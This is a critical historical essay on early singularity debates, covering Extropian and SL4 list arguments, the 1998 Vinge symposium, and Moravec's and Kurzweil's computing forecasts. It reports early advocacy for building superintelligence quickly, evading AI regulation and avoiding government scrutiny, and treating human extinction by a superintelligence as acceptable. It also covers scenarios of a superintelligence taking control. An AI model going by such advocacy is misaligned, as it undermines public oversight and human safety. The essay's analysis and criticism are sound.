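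Other members were losing patience. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, wrote that many extropians saw the singularity as inevitable, easy and "Destiny itself". He thought this belief had no more real support than the claim that the dictatorship of the proletariat was inevitable, and asked for a well-researched paper if anyone had one. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, quoted him with approval and pretended to confuse the singularity with the Rapture. Another critic warned that the idea could lead to cultishness and passivity.

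In his reply, *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) said he had learned from reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a smarter person's work is almost impossible to comprehend. Programming had taught him that being smarter in some area makes progress there vastly faster, and he believed the same was true of research on enhancing intelligence. "It follows that there will be a Singularity," he concluded. That doesn't follow, because each further enhancement might be harder to make, which is the same gap as in Good's argument.

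Twirlip of Greymist (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, made a more interesting objection, using three programming languages from Hofstadter's book. BLooP can only run loops whose length the programmer limits in advance. FLooP removes that limit and can compute things that BLooP can't. GLooP would be a step beyond FLooP, but Hofstadter treats it as a myth, because FLooP can already compute anything that any known kind of computer can. The poster suggested that Yudkowsky, who had described himself as an incomplete human in awe of complete ones, might be like BLooP admiring FLooP. If so, his awe of one higher level of ability was poor evidence that there was another level above it. This objection applies to what Vinge called strong superhumanity, but not to a mind that merely runs faster.

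The charge of passivity annoyed Yudkowsky most. He was arguing that people should create transhumans as soon as possible and let them handle everything else, and he asked how anyone could take that as a reason for inactivity. But three days later Peter McCluskey gave the critics some evidence when he admitted on the list that the idea made him more complacent about cryonics research. Leitl (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied that the harm was already done. He wrote that the singularity was not certain, because growth curves that level off could delay it indefinitely, and that people who had neglected cryonics would regret it on their deathbeds.

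In 1998, *Extropy Online* published several essays on Vinge's claim. One was by More, who was sure that people would build human-level AI but doubted that drastically superhuman minds would immediately follow.

### The claims of September 1998

In 1996 Yudkowsky put enhancing human intelligence first and AI last, because he didn't think an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI, but less than two years later he thought he could design one himself.

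The economist Robin Hanson quoted the passage on shrinking doublings and challenged Yudkowsky to defend it. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, posted on 18 September, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He called the scenario a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. He meant it to show that once technology can improve the minds that produce it, the human pace of progress no longer applies.

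He was right to withdraw the arithmetic, but the remaining claim is weaker than he thought. He wrote that anyone who works with positive feedback will confirm that it vastly speeds things up and tends towards extremes. That depends on how strong the feedback is. When returns are weak (*a* is below 1 in the growth equation), positive feedback produces growth slower than any exponential.

Later in the post, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought he could have an AI with transhuman scientific and technological abilities running within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. The work might take ten years with substantially less computing power, but he thought a large fraction of the existing Internet would be enough, so humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". Yudkowsky,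 who had turned nineteen the week before, said he believed the singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it". He offered no breakdown of the five years. He based the speed of what came next on an assurance from Drexler that nanotechnology would make very fast manufacturing possible.

Eleven days earlier, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky had considered whether humanity would survive the singularity. In 1996 he had been sure that the "Powers", Vinge's name for superhuman minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, would be ethical, and that people would therefore survive. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he now accepted that ethical minds might take humans apart for spare atoms, if only for efficiency. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He wrote that his dedication to the singularity was fairly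 unaffected by whether the probabilities were 0% or 90%.

Yudkowsky knew about the danger, but it didn't change what he thought people should do. Good and Vinge had thought that people could influence the outcome, while Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to work out for itself what was right. In his view, if that required human extinction, no programmer could change it, and a safety researcher would have nothing to work on.

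### A believer becomes an activist

An extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in history. Yudkowsky later asked him for "ownership of the word" and got it, according to a recollection on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, then invited extropians to join a new mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". It would open on 11 April 1999. He reported three complaints about the Extropians list: members talked too little about what to do now, none of them had the resources to do anything, and there were too many bad posts. He would approve each new member personally, but because the movement had plenty of brains and little money, he was prepared to relax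 his standards for "any random millionaire" who thought he or she might be interested.

The charter also barred members from discussing philosophy, ethics or "whether a future is desirable in principle", except to cite a principle briefly in connection with a practical proposal. People who wanted those debates could return to the Extropians list. A practical group can reasonably decline to keep debating its purpose, but the rule meant that the people most determined to build a superintelligence had agreed not to discuss within the group whether the result would be good.

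On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles*, the movement's creed, which he revised in April 2001. It redefines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end", so believing that a singularity is likely is no longer enough. Singularitarians must also regard the singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology, though religious believers may join if they keep their beliefs out of the engineering. Members must be willing to share humanity's fate, which excludes anyone who hopes to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind. The principles do allow members to believe that the singularity will exterminate humanity, if they expect to die too.

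### The moral case for speed

Yudkowsky's first argument for hurrying was that, by his count, 150,000 people were dying every day. He expected a superintelligence to be able to end death, along with poverty, cruelty and every other misery. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see it.

At that rate, about 55 million people die each year. The world had roughly six billion people in 2000, so each percentage point of extinction risk was equivalent to 60 million expected deaths. Counting only people then alive, delaying the singularity by a year would therefore have saved more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced that risk by one percentage point. Yudkowsky did not make this comparison, because he thought delay would make things more dangerous.

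His reason was nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a very short war covering the whole planet. He argued that sooner or later somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. An intelligence could at least have a conscience, whereas a weapon would be blindly destructive, so he thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible. Delay would leave the same choice to a later generation, and many people alive at the time would die of old age in the meantime.

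This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that intelligent minds tend to have a conscience. If a superintelligence could be as indifferent to people as a weapon is, building it before nanotechnological weapons would offer no protection. The argument also depends on those weapons arriving soon, and Yudkowsky admitted in 1998 that he had only an amateur's knowledge of nanotechnology.

The *Principles* rejects the alternative of slowing nanotechnology down. It argues that a ban in Western democracies would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists, much as Vinge had argued about AI. Some technologists feared AI and welcomed nanotechnology, so each side would sabotage the other. A law against nanotechnology would also prepare the way for laws against AI. Yudkowsky compared suppressing technologies to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". He did support efforts to stop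 dangerous technologies from spreading, as governments had done with nuclear weapons, though such efforts require considerable government coercion, which he distrusted.

### A deadline of 2010

Yudkowsky (2000), *The Plan to Singularity*, published on the same day, set out a practical programme. Programmers would build a "seed AI" that was less intelligent than a human at first but could redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed people. It would start as an open-source tool for finding bugs in software, and companies would then build an industry around it because it saved them money. In Yudkowsky (2000), *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, he told the Extropians list that the target date was 2010, though he wrote in the plan itself that 2005 would be better. He presented these dates as deadlines for beating nanotechnology, not as a forecast of when AI would probably arrive.

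Under the plan, the movement succeeds once a single transhuman is powerful enough to prevent disaster and "take the next step into the future". It fails if an event wipes out all intelligent life in the solar system. War and billions of deaths would "probably" count as at least a partial failure. By these definitions, the movement would not obviously have failed if a superintelligence replaced humanity.

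Yudkowsky expected public opposition, and wrote that supporters should be prepared to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if they passed. He thought the project might have to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He wanted rich sympathisers in Silicon Valley, but did not want politicians to interfere or fashionable television programmes to cover the singularity. His planned campaign already aimed to persuade programmers and donors that AI would transform the world, while attracting as little attention as possible from the public and the government.

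The SL4 mailing list started on 6 February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future people can calmly contemplate. The singularity belongs at that level. The list covered existential risks as well as superintelligent AI, so people now had a place to discuss the questions that the 1999 charter had excluded. Some extropians found Yudkowsky's prominence funny. When members of the Singularitarian list considered changing their name that September, John Grigg suggested "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000) told him in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* to wash out his mouth with soap and insisted, "This is not a cult."

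Earlier that month he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He and two supporters had founded the Singularity Institute in July, and he now thought a small private team might build a seed AI with far fewer people and less money than he had expected.

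## The 1998 dispute over Vinge's claim

In August 1998, Robin Hanson set out to test Vinge's version of the singularity. Discussions of the subject usually wandered from one person's idea to another's, and he hoped people would be more critical if they all looked at the same argument. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each and that 13 had done so. Vinge replied to all 13, and anyone could join an open discussion on the list from 6 to 20 September. The magazine Extropy Online then published the results.

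In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson named everyone he had invited to comment. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler were invited but sent no comments. Those who did comment were mostly transhumanists and science-fiction writers, and most of them expected minds greater than ours to appear eventually. Though sympathetic, they together raised most of the objections that critics of the singularity still use.

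Vinge began his reply by reducing his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Much of the dispute was about how fast the change would come. Vinge's 1993 paper had predicted a runaway, but he did not mention speed in either claim.

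### When each improvement is harder than the last

Hanson asked readers to picture an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each round takes less time and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Hanson objected that the engineer would make the easiest improvements first, so later ones would be harder.

He gave no formula. The following illustration is not his, but it makes the point exact. Suppose that each doubling of ability halves the time a given piece of research takes, and that each doubling is f times as hard to achieve as the one before. If the first doubling takes T years, then after n doublings the next one takes

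T · (f/2)^n

years. When f is below 2 these times shrink, and all of them together add up to 2T/(2 − f) years. With T = 2 the results are:

| Hardness factor f | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 1.5 years | 13.5 months | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | never |
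| 3 | 2 years | 3 years | 4.5 years | 227 years | never |

The row for f = 1 is Yudkowsky's 1996 series. In the earlier growth equation, the exponent a equals 2 − log₂ f, so f = 2 gives steady exponential growth.

A runaway can therefore happen even if improvements get harder, as when f is 1.5. Hanson's objection rules out a runaway only if difficulty rises at least as fast as ability. But a runaway can also be slow. With f = 1.9, the doublings take 40 years in total, and the first ten take 16.

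Hanson used evidence about people. Teachers cover the most valuable concepts first, so extra schooling eventually adds less and less to a student's productivity. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had also made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because design tasks got harder as the tools improved.

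Moore's law is the most relevant of these examples because it concerns the technology that a machine intelligence would run on. In the illustration, a steady doubling time means that f is close to 2. But design software sped up only part of the engineers' work, and people did the rest at their old pace, so we can't infer from the steady trend what would happen if machines did all of it. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, considered that case in a post to the list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He wrote that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, which left them free to come up with ideas. If machines supplied the ideas too, he saw no reason why growth would be explosive and not just exponential, though he had no argument that it wouldn't be.

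### One jump or faster growth

Hanson next argued from economics that a machine that thinks faster would make certain kinds of production cheaper, so world output would jump, but it wouldn't necessarily grow faster from then on. For example, if an economy growing at 3% a year gets a single boost of 10%, it will always be 10% larger than it would have been, but it will still grow at 3%. Hanson accepted that larger economies might grow faster, but he argued that this effect had existed for thousands of years and so gave no reason to expect more than a continuation of the historical trend.

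This objection is decisive if machines gain speed only once. But if the faster machines build still faster ones, growth again depends on how hard each jump in speed is to achieve.

Vinge answered by repeating his 1993 analogy, in which minds outpace natural selection by running simulations. On 7 September Hanson read this as a claim that progress accelerates as the processors involved get faster, and he thought history contradicted it. He argued that progress had accelerated enormously in the hundred thousand years before about 1900, while human brains ran at the same speed. Progress hardly accelerated during the twentieth century, even though computers became vastly faster.

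Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers were still too weak to matter, and that human brains did nearly all the world's thinking in 1998. In a few decades, he said, computers might have thousands and then billions of times as much processing power as all of humanity. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, he thought the world's ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson, who was sceptical of Vinge's claim, answered that even this might only make the economy double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That is growth of about 41% a year, which most economists would have found absurd.

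Hanson didn't deny that something like a singularity could happen. He later told the list that he had only said its proponents hadn't explained what it was or given a coherent argument for it. His own model, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), had two modes of economic growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits investment. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half, long after Vinge's window.

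### More's "surge"

Max More asked why human-level AI should be so good at raising intelligence. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not made anyone much smarter. An AI might think faster than one person, but a community of researchers can also speed up its thinking by dividing the work. He thought great improvements in intelligence might come years, decades or even centuries after human-level AI.

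More also doubted that the world would change overnight if a superintelligence appeared. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He thought a few superintelligences would make little difference, and even millions would bring swift progress without a complete break. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robotics, where physical changes might not take so long.

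People can copy software, so anyone with one human-level AI might soon have as many as their hardware could run. Fifteen years later, Sandberg reviewed the economic models in a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) and concluded that extremely rapid growth is likely once minds become cheap to copy. Copying minds would not make an experiment finish sooner, however, so More's point about delays in the physical world is stronger than his point about the supply of researchers.

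Vinge didn't really answer it. He said that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one, but he still expected a very fast one. He spent most of his reply to More on a different possibility, in which nobody ever builds human-level AI. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why it had obviously been impossible all along, and suggested that they might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the logarithmic limit on software that he put forward again in 2003. He also proposed a test. If programmers kept designing their systems in a fully deterministic way, he would bet on the Counterpoint. But if in ten or fifteen years people described the most powerful systems in biological terms, he thought a singularity was probably coming.

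The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had a more general argument for delay. He wrote that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that the world always supplies one, in the form of glitches, power failures and outraged humans. The growth equation shows what he meant. Take a = 2 and subtract a resistance that rises with the cube of ability:

dI/dt = r·I² − c·I³

With resistance, ability levels off at r/c instead of becoming infinite. If r is 0.1 and c is 0.0001, it levels off at 1,000 times its starting value. Vinge had never claimed that ability would become infinite, and the change can still be enormous. He replied that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people they had left behind.

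Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist, suspected that the forecast was a matter of fashion. People had once plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and were now plotting computing power. He thought they always paid most attention to whatever was about to peak. Population is a good example. Researchers in 1960 fitted it to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but according to Sandberg's chapter in More and Vita-More, it stopped following the curve around 1970. Chislenko added that if we could model a small insect now and had a million times the speed and memory in 40 years, we would only get a lot of very fast insects. Vinge conceded the point about fashion, but said that computing power deserves special attention because it plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence. His reply is fair, but it assumes that somebody will solve the design problem that Chislenko's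 insects were meant to illustrate.

### Hanson gives up

On 16 September Hanson posted a message in which Vinge ranked the outcomes he would bet on. The first was a very fast takeoff from networks of many small processors. The second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle takeoff in which people and machines merge into one global organism.

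Half an hour later Hanson conceded, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and a specific argument for it, but by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that there would be big changes once superhuman minds existed. In Hanson's view, Vinge's dramatic views about speed were not part of the concept, and Vinge wasn't willing to defend them. Hanson's criticism was a bit harsh, since Vinge had offered his analogy, but Vinge had not answered the two historical objections to it.

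Yudkowsky was willing to take over. He thought Vinge was right but too abstract, and told Hanson that a real debate needed a specific model with assumptions people could challenge. He saw no reason to stick to Vinge's version, since he thought Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it. Hanson had wanted to avoid departing from that version, because the subject then became "all things to all people". On 18 September he asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that had been through editorial review. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject at length online in 2008, but in a 2013 chapter Sandberg still noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

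### Whether machines would take control

Michael Nielsen, one of the pioneers of quantum computing, questioned a different part of Vinge's claim. He was willing to assume that machines more intelligent than people would exist within a few decades. But Vinge's conclusion that the human era would end required what Nielsen called a dominant AI, one that takes control of every area in which people care about being dominant. Nielsen thought it far from certain that such an AI would emerge. Very intelligent beings may lack the wish or the ability to rule; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly need different things. A superintelligence might similarly occupy a niche that people don't use.

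Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and suggested that the most capable machines might prefer to live on a neutron star. Unfortunately, he added, some second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck here with us. This reply is stronger than its joking tone suggests. Nielsen had shown that intelligence doesn't guarantee a desire for control, but if there are many superintelligences, only one of them needs to want control.

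In his comment, Sandberg asked whether one group could use a new technology to dominate everyone else. The United States built nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from getting them. To dominate, the owner of a technology would need to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every rival project, and willing to do so even if desperate opponents struck back. Sandberg thought this unlikely because he expected superintelligence to come after years of research by competing groups. He also argued that new technology spreads through trade and publication, and that developing it takes specialists in so many fields that a small group would find it very hard to get far ahead in all of them.

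Much of this depends on how quickly a leader can turn its lead into overwhelming power. If it takes decades, rivals can copy a leader who is two years ahead, but if it takes a week, they can't. Vinge agreed with much of Sandberg's analysis, but he already feared a fast takeoff during an arms race, because each side would take very big risks in the final hours.

### Goldfish and butterflies

Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they can't understand anything abstract. In theories of language and computation, there is a sharp difference between general systems, which can express a very wide range of ideas, and limited ones, and humans are already general. People had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work, and groups of people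 already manage systems that no individual could. He therefore thought we could understand much about minds more capable than our own, even if the details were beyond any one person.

Finney thought that even an insect can predict something about humans. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it flies away from large animals. Since some people do try to catch butterflies, this is a successful prediction at its own level. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

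Nielsen looked for things that no mind could do, however intelligent. Special relativity appears to rule out signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved, using only facts known since the 1920s, that nobody can build a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists had proved that some problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. Such results show that "completely unknowable" was an exaggeration, though they are little help in predicting how posthumans would behave, as Nielsen more or less admitted when he turned to politics and economics.

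Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. In it, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because it would draw on vast unconscious processing. Hanson had begged him to rebuke the fans who used "unknowable" to shut down discussion. Vinge didn't rebuke anyone, but he said speculating about superhumans was fun and, in a slow takeoff, would be a matter of life and death.

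### Park benches

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had combined three claims: that progress will become extremely fast ("verticality"), that minds far beyond ours will exist ("superintelligence"), and that we can't know what happens afterwards ("unpredictability"). Bostrom did not object to early dates, and *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. But he doubted unpredictability even if the other two claims were true, and he thought it was a mistake to make it part of the definition of the singularity.

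Bostrom argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody could tell which present actions would make it better or worse, and so nobody would have a reason to try to steer it. Vinge had urged people to set good initial conditions while also calling the results unknowable. Bostrom's argument shows why Vinge couldn't hold both views in their strong form. AI safety campaigners have the same reason to reject the strong claim of unpredictability.

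Bostrom also argued that people can influence what the first superintelligences value, because people will build them or become them. A superintelligence would have the power to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly where the world was heading. He called this the "track hypothesis", because each plausible set of values leads to its own end state, and once history is on one of these tracks it stays there. We might still be unable to work out the end state in detail. If a superintelligence valued having as much pleasure as possible, for example, it could be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would produce the most.

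The argument depends on a machine's values staying the same as it gets smarter. Bostrom rejected the common idea that a sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and choose some worthier goal. He thought that might be a fact about human psychology, if it was true at all. He wrote that there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible.

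He used the example to make a point about goals, not as a warning. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine, and thought a superintelligence would get unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake. He did not discuss how likely that mistake was, though he later worked on the danger at length.

Yudkowsky's comment for the same symposium took almost the opposite view. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity. He argued that if superintelligent beings exterminated us, they would do so for reasons we would accept if we were as intelligent as they were. He also thought it dangerous to give an AI fixed goals, because an AI told to serve humans might come to interpret "humans" as "robots" or "serve" as "exterminate". He preferred to give it only goals it could support by logic, because if its reasoning went wrong, those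 goals would collapse and the machine would stop.

This shows that Yudkowsky already understood how a badly specified goal could kill people, but he concluded that programmers should not specify goals at all. That would be safe only if a machine could discover morality by reasoning, and if discovering it would motivate the machine to act on it. He acknowledged that morality might be arbitrary, in which case he "could be suicidally wrong". If Bostrom was right about the park benches, intelligence would not make an AI safe, and the outcome would depend entirely on the goals its builders gave it.

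Sandberg worried about how such ideas affected the people who held them. In 1996 he had complained that extropians treated the singularity as destiny. Now, in a passage that the writer Damien Broderick quoted in his comment, Sandberg separated three versions of the idea. In the first, which he called the "Transcension", people change into something completely different and unknowable. In the second, the curve of progress passes its steepest point and begins to slow. In the third, the singularity is only a horizon beyond which we can't predict much. He thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version because its believers saw it as all-powerful and inevitable, felt helpless, and stopped asking questions, much as religious believers do when they call something the will of God.

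Vinge said the prediction horizon was part of what he had meant all along. But he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's essay, which made him suspicious of his own judgement. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was good and more or less inevitable. Vinge noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims, and said that such claims are sometimes true.

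## Ray Kurzweil and the law of accelerating returns, 1999 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, also presented the singularity as good and inevitable, and he soon reached a far larger audience than the extropians had. His companies had built reading machines for the blind and speech recognition software. He offered the singularity as a forecast based on data, and he gave dates. Those dates depend on how much computing the human brain does, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had been trying to estimate since the early 1970s.

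### Moravec measures the brain

Moravec first estimated that the brain performs about a trillion switching operations a second. The computers AI researchers had at the time performed a million. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his figure therefore looked "horribly pessimistic". His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs.

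For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and engineers had written robot vision programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave an updated version of the calculation:

- The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second.
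- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
- Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion.

The last step is the shakiest, and Moravec himself called it "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. In 1988 he had multiplied by only 10,000 and got 10 trillion, which he described in *The Universal Robot* as the power of ten thousand Cray supercomputers. He later explained that he had switched from scaling by the number of neurons to scaling by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But by the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give one trillion. The choice between neurons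 and volume can change the answer a hundredfold.

Moravec also checked the figure against chess. He estimated that Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the brain's power when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and almost any estimate of the brain's power would pass the test if one chose a suitable fraction.

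In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach his target before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Ten years later he had raised the target tenfold, but he still expected home computers to reach it before 2030, because prices had fallen faster than he had assumed.

A thousandfold error in the brain estimate equals about ten doublings of computer power. That shifts the date by ten years if power doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, or by twenty years if it doubles every two years, as it did after the war. The date is therefore much less sensitive to mistakes about the brain than to mistakes about the trend, since a thousandfold shortfall would be permanent if hardware stopped improving.

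Moravec thought the software would follow because AI programs had tended to improve when researchers got faster machines. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about a million instructions a second. After 1990, that power doubled every year, and robots began to drive cross-country. This is decent evidence that slow hardware had held back work on vision and speech, but it doesn't show that hardware as powerful as the brain would be enough for general intelligence.

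### A law for everything that evolves

Kurzweil put forward his "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He gave a fuller version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to the law, evolution speeds up because it uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones. For example, DNA allowed faster biological experiments, and design software helps engineers make the next generation of computers. People also put more money into a process as it becomes more cost-effective, which increases the rate of growth.

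Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, *Homo sapiens* developed over hundreds of thousands of years, and by 2001 a major technological change took only a few years.

Kurzweil's best evidence was the price of computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he pointed out that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression had visibly affected the curve.

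Kurzweil counted five computing technologies over this period: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. Each technology followed an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as the technology approaches its limits. But a new technology took over each time, so progress across the whole sequence remained exponential. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

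Kurzweil had described the data differently in a 1995 talk, later published in *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001). He said that a logarithmic chart of every computer since 1890 makes "an essentially straight line", which means a constant doubling time. By 2001 he saw a line that curved upwards. Moravec's chart of 150 machines also curves upwards, so his change of mind seems reasonable. But the curvature is what makes Kurzweil's forecasts so dramatic, and it is subtle enough that he had missed it himself.

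### The equations

Kurzweil's 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a given sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. It begins with two assumptions:

V = C1 · W

W = C2 · Integral (0 to t) V

The first makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second says that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they give ordinary exponential growth:

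V = Ca · Cb ^ (Cc · t)

To get growth whose rate also grows, Kurzweil adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it rises exponentially too:

N = C4 ^ (C5 · t)

W = C2 · Integral (0 to t) (N · V)

V = Ca · (Cb ^ (Cc · t)) ^ (Cd · t)

He calls the last line a double exponential, but it isn't one. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca · Cb ^ (Cc · Cd · t²). Its growth rate rises steadily, by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil's 2005 book corrected this in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), where the same assumptions give

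W = W₀ · exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t))

which is a true double exponential. The conclusion had been right and the algebra wrong.

The assumption that V is proportional to W matters more. Two years before Kurzweil's essay, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) used the same letters for the same quantities and tried several rules for how V depends on W. If computers produce the knowledge, growth is exponential when V equals W, but V becomes infinite at a finite date when V equals W². The same happens if each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, as a better algorithm and a better circuit multiply each other's effects.

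Kurzweil wrote that innovations generally do multiply, so he called his own rule conservative. With the multiplying rule, his model would have predicted infinite computing power. In 2005 he dismissed such results because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because past trends fit a double exponential. These are fair reasons, but they mean he chose the smooth curve because it looked right rather than deriving it from how innovation works.

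His dates come from a separate formula that he fitted to the data:

CPS/$1K = 10^(6.00 · ((20.40/6.00)^((A13 − 1900)/100)) − 11.00)

The left side of the formula is calculations per second for $1,000, and A13 stands for the year, apparently a leftover spreadsheet cell reference. The implied doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2050. Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second. The total is 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. On this curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049.

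Because the doublings keep getting shorter, errors about the brain cost even less time than they did for Moravec:

| If the brain needs more power by a factor of | Delay by Kurzweil's estimate | Delay if power doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 9 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| a million | 17 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| a billion | 24 years | 30 years | 60 years |

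### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. To get his figure, one has to count each decade at the rate it reaches in its final year:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

But the rate rises gradually during each decade. A continuous calculation gives

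(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,760 years

so he overstated his own result by more than a third. He seems to have made the same mistake when he said that a century of progress would take only 25 years. Final-year rates give exactly 100 (20 + 40 + 40), but the continuous sum gives 67, and a full century of progress would take about 30 years.

Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century depends mostly on the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubles every 20 years instead of every ten, the figure falls to about 890. Kurzweil could measure the price of computing, but he had no comparable unit for progress as a whole. He estimated the doubling time from the intervals between major innovations, so the result depends on which innovations one counts.

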